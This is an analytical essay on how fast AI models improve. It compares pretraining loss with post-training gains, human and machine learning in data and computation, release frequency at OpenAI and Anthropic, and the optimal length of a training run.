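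Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary more. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The NanoGPT speedrun has been faster, with The Decoder reporting a gain of 33 times in roughly two years, or nearly sixfold a year, but its contestants train one tiny model towards one target. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies.

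Davidson also guesses how the companies arrive at such figures, using invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Judging by its scaling curve, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. But some algorithms help more at larger scale. With only 10^25 operations, the new algorithms might match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then have depended on having more chips.

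If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year. If OpenAI's base models had followed that trend before 2026, making loss fall seven times as fast would have required at least seven years of growth in a single year, which is 14^7, or about a hundred million times. Even if efficiency grew tenfold, effective compute would grow only about fiftyfold. OpenAI's base models must therefore have fallen well behind the trend during the plateau, unless the curve is badly distorted.

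In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then got it working around the time of GPT-5.5. By gw's account, about five or six months separated that model from GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. Between the two models, OpenAI could have applied two years of accumulated human research and used its spare computing power for a few overlapping runs. gw called this explanation the null hypothesis and criticized METR for leaving it out.

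If gw is right, part of the 2026 slope reflects a one-time recovery and will not continue. The explanation still fits the capability view, because OpenAI kept releasing models throughout the stall and its base models caught up only once pretraining worked. But algorithms could have improved while the loss stayed flat, because a company can use a more efficient algorithm to make a cheaper model of the same quality.

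### The gains that loss leaves out

OpenAI's finished models improved during the years when its base models stalled. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ in loss by about 0.002, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's AECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise have almost the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140, as IT之家 reported.

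*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, it can misrank finished models' capabilities. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Post-training can replace a large amount of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* illustrates this with rough costs. OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With newer techniques, $2 million of post-training could bring a $20 million base model to the same overall performance. Total development costs may not have fallen, since OpenAI also needed more compute for experiments.

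*nostalgebraist's Shortform* broke down the 2024 speed-up on the Epoch index by company and found it in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up only in late 2025. OpenAI therefore pulled ahead while its base models were hardly improving, which is hard to explain by base models alone.

Defenders of the capability view can answer that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. Pachocki calls this elicitation, and GPT-4 fits the description, since it could reason in steps before OpenAI trained models specifically to do so. On this account, post-training lets a company catch up with what its base models make possible, but after that it needs a better base model. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning rapidly reaching the scale of pretraining. If the effect ends there, it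 will have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

This answer is hard to test unless someone measures the base model's hidden abilities before post-training. Otherwise, whenever post-training improves a model, someone can say that the base model had the ability all along. The claim that the gains will run out is easier to check. If it is true, models with equally good bases should soon stop improving.

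Ivanov's data on 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, provide such a check. The models have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its base model, which measures how poorly the base model predicts text. At a fixed loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall gained 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

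Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and it can change considerably when the sample is restricted to a single laboratory. Still, if the share is about half, neither pretraining nor post-training is a minor contributor. Both sides of the dispute would also have to account for that split, because a laboratory can make post-training gains by updating an existing model but needs further pretraining to lower the loss.

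## How human learning time compares with machine training time

A model trains for months, while a person studies for about twenty years. This difference in calendar time does not by itself show that short cycles drive AI progress, because people and models also differ in how much data they receive, how much computation they use and how many workers their training produces.

| Scale | Person | Frontier model | Comparison |
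|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 20 years | 55 days to 4 months | Model 60 to 130 times faster |
| Words received | About 200 million | 15 to 40 trillion tokens | Model uses 74,000 to 200,000 times as many |
| Computation | About 6 × 10^23 operations | 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | Model uses 160 to 800 times as much |
| Workers produced | One | As many copies as the available chips can run | Model far ahead |

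### Months against years

Twenty years of human education is about 133 times as long as the 55 days DeepSeek spent pretraining V3. It is 60 times as long as four months, a common outside estimate for the largest training runs. Including research time narrows the gap further, to a factor of ten for GPT-5.5, which took two years of work.

DeepSeek's run was short because about 2,000 chips shared work that would have taken a single chip about 310 years. In parallel training, groups of chips process different passages at the same time, and the training program combines their corrections into one update. A person can't take in many lessons at the same time and combine them this way. DeepSeek's chips processed about three million tokens a second, so they would need about a minute to process everything a person hears and reads while growing up.

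DeepMind's AlphaStar program learned the strategy game StarCraft II several times faster than a person by the calendar, but needed more than ten thousand times as much play. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reconstructs its training from published details. Twelve training set-ups each generated about 25,000 game steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of play, for a total of roughly 13,300 years of games. AlphaStar also trained on about 18 years of recorded human games. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

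### Counting words and sights

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, this comes to about 200 million words. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. If each token counts as a word, these models received about 74,000 and 200,000 times as much text as a person. Patel put the ratio close to a million because he assumed that some frontier models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) put it lower, at roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

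None of these ratios adjusts for how much the learner learns. A frontier model learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, which no person does, so some of the extra text goes toward this broader knowledge.

Children also learn by looking. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that counting this visual input removes the gap. According to slides from AMI Labs (2026), a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four and receives about one byte a second through each of two million optic nerve fibres, for a total of 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about the same amount, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

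These estimates are uncertain. In 2024 LeCun assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries ten bytes a second. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* instead used about ten bits a second, based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, and allowed for the overlap between the two eyes. It estimates that a 12-year-old has received 4 to 15 times as much information through sight as a 40-trillion-token text collection contains, depending on whether the text is measured as stored or compressed.

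But the ranking flips if one counts in tokens, as AI developers do. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another of Patel's essays from 2026, notes that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. At that rate, the roughly 105,000 waking hours before adulthood amount to about 105 billion tokens, 140 to 380 times fewer than the text collections contain. Whether the child has more data than the model or much less depends on the unit, because a token of video stands for far more raw data than a token of text.

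A better test is whether people need all that visual data. Patel points out that blind people are as intelligent as everyone else. LeCun answers, in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that blind children get their data through touch. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that vision probably supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a child blind from birth receives less than a hundredth as much data as a sighted child and learns to reason just as well. This is strong evidence that the amount of visual data doesn't explain human learning. LeCun could still be right that acting in the physical world matters, since blind children do that too.

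### Computation in a brain and in a data centre

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance. At that rate, a 20-year education (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds) takes about 6 × 10^23 operations.

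Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations, roughly 800 times as many as a human education. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26, or under 160 times as many as a human education.

The brain figure could be wrong by several powers of ten. It also describes the computing power needed to perform tasks, and nobody knows how much of the brain's activity goes into learning. The person's brain would have to perform about 8 × 10^17 operations a second for the full twenty years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, has raised the possibility that neurons compute more than people think.

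On Carlsmith's figure, the brain performs about 3 × 10^15 operations for every word a person receives. A model trained with 10^26 operations on 40 trillion tokens performs 2.5 × 10^12 per token, less than a thousandth as many. The comparison is crude because much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving, but it suggests that people may learn more from each word partly because they process it more.

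### Forecasts based on biology

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used similar arithmetic in 2020 to forecast when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each of Cotra's "biological anchors" was a guess, based on a quantity in nature, at how much computation training such an AI would take.

The lifetime anchor started from the computation a brain does as one person learns, about 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years). The evolution anchor counted the computation in every nervous system since the first one evolved, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to anchors in between, which assumed a network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much data training it would take. Cotra combined these guesses with trends in spending, chips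 and algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

The starting figure for the lifetime anchor proved too low for the algorithms of the time, because Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation without transforming the world. The evolution anchor is still about 2 × 10^14 times larger than Grok 4's run. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, laboratories would need about twenty more years to reach it. Estimates between the two anchors depend on sample efficiency, meaning how much more data a machine needs than a person.

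In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median forecast earlier, to about 2040. This was partly because Cotra set a lower bar: AI that could automate AI research might be enough to lead to the other capabilities needed. Cotra also thought it more likely that models could reach that bar by training on short tasks, which takes much less computation than training on long ones.

### One education, many workers

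Twenty years of education produce one worker, whereas a laboratory that finishes training a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that developers typically run a frontier model on about eight chips. A cluster of 2,000 such chips could therefore run 250 copies the day after training ended, and each copy can handle many conversations at once.

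Patel notes that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Over a billion sessions, the roughly $200 million that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4.5 comes to 20 cents per session. Training data can likewise be divided among the copies of a model. If 74,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3 are running, its training data comes to about 200 million tokens per copy, no more than a person receives.

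Copies of a model are less useful than the same number of people in that every copy starts with the same gaps, while among 74,000 people with different educations, some will know what others missed. Copying has a larger advantage when something improves, because a laboratory can switch every copy to a better model almost at once. A better way of teaching mathematics takes years to reach the workforce, since each child has to learn from the beginning.

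### The view that models are poor learners

Patel and Sutskever both think that AI models' speed and the ability to copy them hide a basic weakness, which is that models need many more examples than people do to learn a skill. Patel doubts that developers have improved sample efficiency much over the last few years and thinks they have mostly added more and better data. Companies pay hundreds of specialists to produce examples for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

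If Patel is right, the gain from one model to the next is weak evidence of whether models are becoming better learners. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) partly supports this view, describing it as quite plausible that better data accounts for a large share of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress.

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming: one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that today's models resemble the first student, only more so. A model can therefore do brilliantly on a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first.

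LeCun goes further and rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS." His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and is building world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because most of the detail is random, so his systems predict a simplified description of the scene. In July he was still arguing that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this, because his complaint is about the physical world, but they show how much a system can achieve without those abilities.

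### What a child's share of words can teach a machine

The BabyLM Challenge tests sample efficiency directly. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a person encounters by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. In the first contest, the winning models outscored Meta's Llama 2 on the organizers' tests, even though Llama 2 had trained on vastly more text.

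*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results up to this September. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

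Models do much worse on rarer constructions. One model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of rarer constructions and barely beat chance at forming questions. The comparison also favors the models, because many of them went through their data up to ten times, while a child hears a sentence once. Training on speech addressed to children brought no consistent advantage over training on Wikipedia, which suggests that the models don't learn the way children do.

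Still, a small model can learn most of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, so grammar can't be why models are trained on trillions of tokens. Much of the remaining text presumably teaches facts and skills, and some of it also teaches the model to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on as little text as a child encounters don't reliably develop this ability. It cites earlier research in which the necessary mechanisms developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the challenge's limit.

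### How much evolution explains

One objection is that the comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution spent shaping the brain. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, which is an overestimate, since three billion letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good learning procedure, including inborn rewards such as curiosity, but adults have to learn most of what they know during their own lives.

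Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of human vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation, yet people learn them reliably from little practice. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning method than models do.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that much of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. It describes an experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple platform game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes because they already knew that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. With the main visual cues hidden, they took more than twenty minutes. Their brains were the same in both versions, so most of their speed came from prior knowledge.

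A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered around 200 million miles without a driver, but the teenager also has 16 years of experience of the physical world. Byrnes accepts this but argues that experience doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, a developer could let an existing learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then give it 30 hours in a car, and have a competent driver. Nobody can do this, although it would be far easier than what Waymo has done.

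The author replies that a model large enough to learn this way would not fit in a car, and that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. Both sides agree that something is missing, but they disagree about whether ordinary research will supply it.

### Larger models and more computation

Size may explain some of the human advantage. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, against a rumoured 5 to 10 trillion parameters in the largest models, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss. The scaling law for loss, written with separate terms for size and data, shows how far this can go:

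*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and B and β are fitted constants, like A and α. When a developer divides computation efficiently between size and data, the two fractions are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would reduce the first fraction to zero, so the second could double without raising the loss. With β at about 0.3, the data could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. Patel argues from this that size can't close a gap of many thousandfold. The law was fitted to models that all learn in much the same way, so it can't rule out a different method that uses size better.

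Developers also have easy ways to save data, though they rarely need them. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. If this saving and the saving from size multiplied, which nobody has shown, they would together cut the data needed by a factor of about 40. That would still leave a roughly 2,000-fold gap for DeepSeek-V3.

Game-playing programs have come closer to human learning times by practising in simulations. EfficientZero V2 learns its own simulation of an Atari game. After about two hours of real play, its median score across 26 games was above the human baseline. But it uses far more computation for each moment of real play than an ordinary program. People still beat every program in the comparison on nine of the games, mostly ones with rare rewards or large spaces to explore.

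*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most further reductions in training data will require more computation. Developers have so far had little reason to make this trade, since text was plentiful and chips were scarce. Models may therefore use data inefficiently partly because their developers optimized for something else.

### Learning on the job

A trained model can also learn within a single session. Given one example of an unfamiliar notation, it can often use the notation correctly immediately, much as a person would. Patel grants that learning within the session is what matters to a user, and that models have clearly been getting better at it. Keeping what was learned for later sessions is the difficulty. Employees often take six months to become useful, and a model that starts every session afresh never builds up those months of experience.

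Six months of work might fit into a prompt. At 2,000 words an hour, 26 working weeks come to about two million words. Patel reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, uses 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in the prompt. Two million tokens would therefore take about 640 gigabytes for one user, more than four times the size of the model. Newer designs need less memory, but the amount still grows with the information the model has to retain.

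The alternative is to store the lessons in the model's weights, which takes far less space. Llama 3 70B's weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training data, about 35 million times less than a token takes up in the prompt. But training the weights requires many examples. The coding tool Cursor updates one of its models from user feedback, learning the same thing from more than 400 million requests a day. One employee's week at one company provides far fewer examples.

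Patel's preferred solution is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model has information in its context that the original model lacks. The developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without seeing the session, so that its weights store the useful lessons and the transcript can be discarded. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work with someone for a week and keep what it learned if that person approves.

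A model that improved every week from its own work would make progress between releases, so the time from one base model to the next would matter less. Copies of the model would add to this effect. Patel suggested to Sutskever that if thousands of copies learned different jobs and a laboratory merged what they had learned, a single model could do all of those jobs.

### When data efficiency matters less

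A company that wants to automate bookkeeping cares how much automation will cost and when it will be ready, so the number of training examples matters only if it affects one of those. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that models could automate many jobs quickly even if they still needed a hundred times as much data as people, because an extra copy of a model costs only the computation to run it. Patel agrees about common tasks, and compares a model to a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train a person that way, but a laboratory can afford to do it with a model because it can copy the result.

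The argument fails where examples are scarce or slow to arrive. Nobody can run a thousand identical election campaigns, and it may take years to find out whether a new business's strategy worked. In such cases an inefficient learner can't compensate with more chips, because they don't make real-world data arrive any faster.

AI research lies somewhere between the two. Forethought expects that when AI systems first match human researchers overall, they will be more numerous and faster but still worse at learning from little data. It expects data shortages to slow progress but not stop it, partly because those systems could work on better learning algorithms. Patel similarly describes the laboratories' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

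### Why a generation is not a release cycle

A model release is a poor counterpart to a human generation. AI developers release a new model every few months and a human generation takes about 25 years, but each generation of people has much the same brains as the last. Human ability has grown over the centuries mostly because people wrote down what they discovered, taught it to others and built better tools, and they can do all of this within a single generation.

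In one small example, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants sped up training by building on one another's improvements, without needing to be replaced by more capable people. The human counterpart of a development cycle is closer to the time between one person's discovery and the next person's use of it. That can be days in a contest like this and decades in some fields.

Understanding can also keep growing long after a discovery. Forethought observes that people now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917. A student today can learn in a few years what took physicists generations to work out, because the twenty years of education pass on that accumulated work.

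Models also depend on knowledge inherited from earlier people. The trillions of tokens in a training set are mostly the writing of millions of people over many years, and the 55 days DeepSeek took to train a model don't include the time people took to create that knowledge. The length of a human generation limits how quickly people can replace one another and how quickly a new kind of schooling reaches everyone, but not how quickly people add to what they know. The ratio between twenty years and a few months is therefore not a measure of how much faster AI should improve than human knowledge does.

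## Whether development cycles have become shorter

The short-cycle view assumes that AI developers now get from one model to the next sooner than they used to. Public releases seem to confirm this, though some other measures of cycle length have not shortened. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. It also quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, as expecting a new model every day by early 2027.

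### What release counts measure

When releases from several companies are counted together, the average gap between them can shrink even if no company speeds up. If eight companies each release a model every six weeks, their combined releases come about five days apart on average. Segreto's *The Release Clock* put the average gap across the industry at 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026, and attributed the change largely to new competitors. 新智元 added at least 28 flagship models from ten Chinese developers to the 14 that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by 22 September, and calculated an average of one release every six days.

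Counting one company at a time avoids this problem. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first part of 2026. Anthropic therefore did start releasing models more often, and its fourfold drop was slightly larger than the industry's over the same period.

Mark Sullivan counted only flagship models in his article on release dates, which was written for Fast Company and published in Arabic by Asharq Al-Awsat. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and one every 26 days from 1 July to 22 September. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. Segreto and Sullivan give 29 and 46 days for the same company over roughly the same months, presumably because they counted different things. The second-half averages also rest on very few launches, since those twelve weeks have room for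 only about three gaps of 26 days and fewer than two of 51.

Sullivan found that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed at either company during 2026. Anthropic's Opus models, taken alone, show no speed-up either. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the gaps were 57 and 60 days. Anthropic's total rose because it launched models from other lines in between. One was Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which some people greeted like a moon landing, according to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*

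Cheaper variants inflate the counts further. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the low-cost Luna. These could count as one release or three, and the limited preview before them could count as another. Opus 5.5 is harder to classify. Anthropic said it matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, which is a real improvement for customers but doesn't extend what the best models can do.

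A release count can also miss the more important work, because it includes a small update immediately but leaves out a much larger project until launch. On 2 September, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash, an update it promoted for coding and AI agent tasks, according to IT之家. It had already begun pretraining its next generation, Gemini 4, in July and called that run its most ambitious yet, 新智元 reported.

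### Commercial reasons to release often

Customers now move to new models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that a model's traffic had a half-life of about six weeks and that most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. If use falls steadily at that rate, a model still has about 65% of its traffic after 26 days and 43% after 51, so a company that waits longer between releases risks losing more traffic to rivals. However, models lose traffic quickly partly because new ones are released so often.

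Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that AI developers are competing for customers' budgets and want to remind programmers that they are moving at least as fast as their rivals, according to IT之家. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to go public within the next year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the companies first need to show investors that the billions spent have produced a process that can keep delivering results, rather than a single achievement. A steady run of releases is one way to show this. Rolfes thought the harder question was whether faster releases would bring lasting revenue or just shorten each model's life.

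Companies already replace models soon after releasing them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for 14 October, less than six months later. Each replacement also makes work for customers. A programmer who tuned an application for Opus 5 in late July found two months later that some requests to Opus 5.5 returned errors, because Anthropic had changed which settings the model accepted.

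Arnal Dayaratna, who follows software development at the research firm IDC, questioned whether laboratories were yet seeing the effects of AI that improves itself. He attributed faster releases to a better understanding of what the market wants and to pressure from developers of open models. Research may also have sped up, but a company with a good commercial reason to release more often would probably do so either way, so the number of releases isn't enough to tell whether it has.

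### Training runs grew longer

Training runs got longer for most of the AI boom. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five that had used the most training computation at the time. Training time multiplied by about 1.4 each year, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, a run that took one month in 2020 would have taken almost four months by 2024.

Longer runs supplied a large part of the growth in computation. The total equals the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 leading developers had increased the number of chips by 1.69 times a year, their speed by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and training time's share of the growth is

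*ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.41 + ln 1.53) = 0.425 ÷ 1.294 ≈ 33%*

The three factors together imply growth of about 3.6 times a year. If run lengths had stayed the same, computation would have grown by only about 2.4 times a year. (Measured directly, it grew by about 4.2 times. The figures differ because Epoch AI does not have all three factors for every model.)

Progress on the Epoch index sped up in April 2024, while frontier training runs were getting longer, so shorter runs are a poor explanation for the speedup. A better version of the short-cycle view is that laboratories shortened development cycles by skipping new pretraining runs, as OpenAI did when it built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o.

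More recent evidence suggests that training runs may have stopped getting longer. Large runs in 2024, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, took up to about 90 days. If their length had kept growing by 1.4 times a year, they would have taken nearly six months in 2026, but outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which also suggests that their runs were not very long, because a large company has enough chips to do that much computation quickly.

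### The optimal length of a run

A developer could get a better model by training for longer, but it would be committed to the chips and algorithms available at the start of the run, while competitors who start later can use better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can be before this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of more training.

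Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a date T. It chooses the starting date S. Chips and algorithms improve continuously at a combined rate g, so each dollar spent at time S buys training at a speed proportional to e^(gS). The run then lasts T − S, and the total effective compute is proportional to

*F(S) = e^(gS) × (T − S)*

To find the best starting date, take the derivative with respect to S and set it to zero:

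*F′(S) = e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0*

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives

*T − S = 1/g*

If the developer waits a day to start, the whole run becomes faster by a small fixed percentage but loses one day. Waiting is worth it if the run is very long, because one day is a tiny share of it, but in a short run the lost day outweighs the gain, so the developer should have started earlier. The gain and the loss balance when the run's length is 1/g.

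Epoch AI estimated that algorithms were improving by a factor of 3 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.35. As continuous rates, these add up to g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/g ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI calculated that training runs would reach the optimal length around May 2027 if they kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

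The answer depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues originally assumed that algorithms improved by only about 1.7 times a year, a figure from image-recognition research, and calculated several cases:

| What improves during the wait | Optimal run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and the budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
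| Chips and the budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and the budget | 6.5 months |

A growing budget makes the optimal training run shorter, because a developer that starts later has more money as well as better technology. If the developer can add new chips during the run, it can spend the extra money without delaying the start, so this reason to wait largely disappears. The training method is harder to change mid-run. Epoch AI thinks developers can now add chips during a run, so it left budget growth out of its 8.6-month estimate.

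Effective compute also changes fairly little near the optimal run length. With g at 1.40, a six-month run gets about 94% of the effective compute of an optimal run that finishes on the same date, and a four-month run gets about 80%. A developer that expects to lose customers during a longer run may reasonably accept the smaller model.

Because g is in the formula's denominator, faster algorithmic progress shortens the best training run. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as rumours inside AI companies suggest, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about 4.6. Short training runs can therefore be a result of rapid progress, and anyone who concludes that they are what makes fast-moving laboratories fast may have cause and effect reversed.

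### Whether developers follow the formula

The calculation assumes that developers buy their chips, work to a fixed deadline and care only about effective compute per dollar, and that technology improves smoothly. Sevilla and colleagues justified the fixed deadline by imagining many laboratories that start training at different times. In any given quarter, the laboratory that releases the model trained with the most computation will be the one whose training run was closest to the best length, even if no laboratory planned it.

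Relaxing the other assumptions mostly favours shorter runs. A developer that is unsure about future technology has a reason not to commit its money for long. One that rents its chips should wait until close to the deadline, then train briefly on many at once. Equipment failures also make long runs harder. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 linked machines, the team couldn't keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time without repairs.

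Developers' past behaviour fits the theory poorly. Across 95 earlier training runs, the chips were on average about two and a half years behind the newest available, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better hardware would have used newer chips. They also had little to gain from a short delay, since new generations of chips arrive only every year or two. A company can keep using its chips after a run ends, so it loses less by buying them late than the formula implies.

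In practice, developers seem to weigh how much a model is still improving during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. The longest of those 95 runs, from 2019, lasted six months. That is well below the 8.6-month limit, but many other theories would have predicted this too. The formula is better supported as a rough ceiling on run length than as an account of how companies choose that length.

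### From one base model to the next

The time between base models is more relevant to the short-cycle view, because it includes the research between training runs. OpenAI's record is the easiest to follow. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer, which normally requires pretraining from scratch. GPT-4.5 followed in late February 2025, according to Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* The blog longform.social described GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the first fully retrained model since GPT-4.5. The gaps were about 14, 9 and 14 months, with no clear trend towards shorter ones, although OpenAI released many models in those three years.

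GPT-5.6 was released to the general public on 9 July, only 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, and its base model had a far lower pretraining loss. GPT-6 Astra followed eight weeks later. If both models have a new or substantially retrained base, the interval between OpenAI's base models fell from more than a year to two or three months in 2026, a far larger change than any in how often it releases models.

Yet these models took longer to develop than the time between their releases. According to IT之家, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the product of years of research and heavy investment. That work must have begun long before GPT-5.6 was ready. GPT-4.5 is a clearer example of long development. Transformer noted that its training data ended in October 2023, 16 months before its release.

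### Overlapping runs and Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic's internal models give a view of this pipeline without the effect of launch dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates that METR reported for three unreleased models, all of which Anthropic had built within about six months:

| METR's name for the model | Training run completed |
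|---|---|
| Model 2 | July 2026 |
| Model 3 | August to September 2026 |
| Model 4 | September to October 2026 |

The midpoints of these periods are about six weeks and then a month apart. Because the dates are vague, the true average gap could be from about two weeks to two months.

Finishing a model every month or so doesn't mean that a training run takes a month. Suppose each run takes three months and a laboratory starts one in April, one in May and one in June. The models finish in July, August and September, and if the laboratory keeps starting a run each month, it will go on finishing one each month. In general,

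*number of runs under way = length of each run ÷ time between completions*

With three-month runs and one completion a month, three runs are always under way. With one-month runs, only one is.

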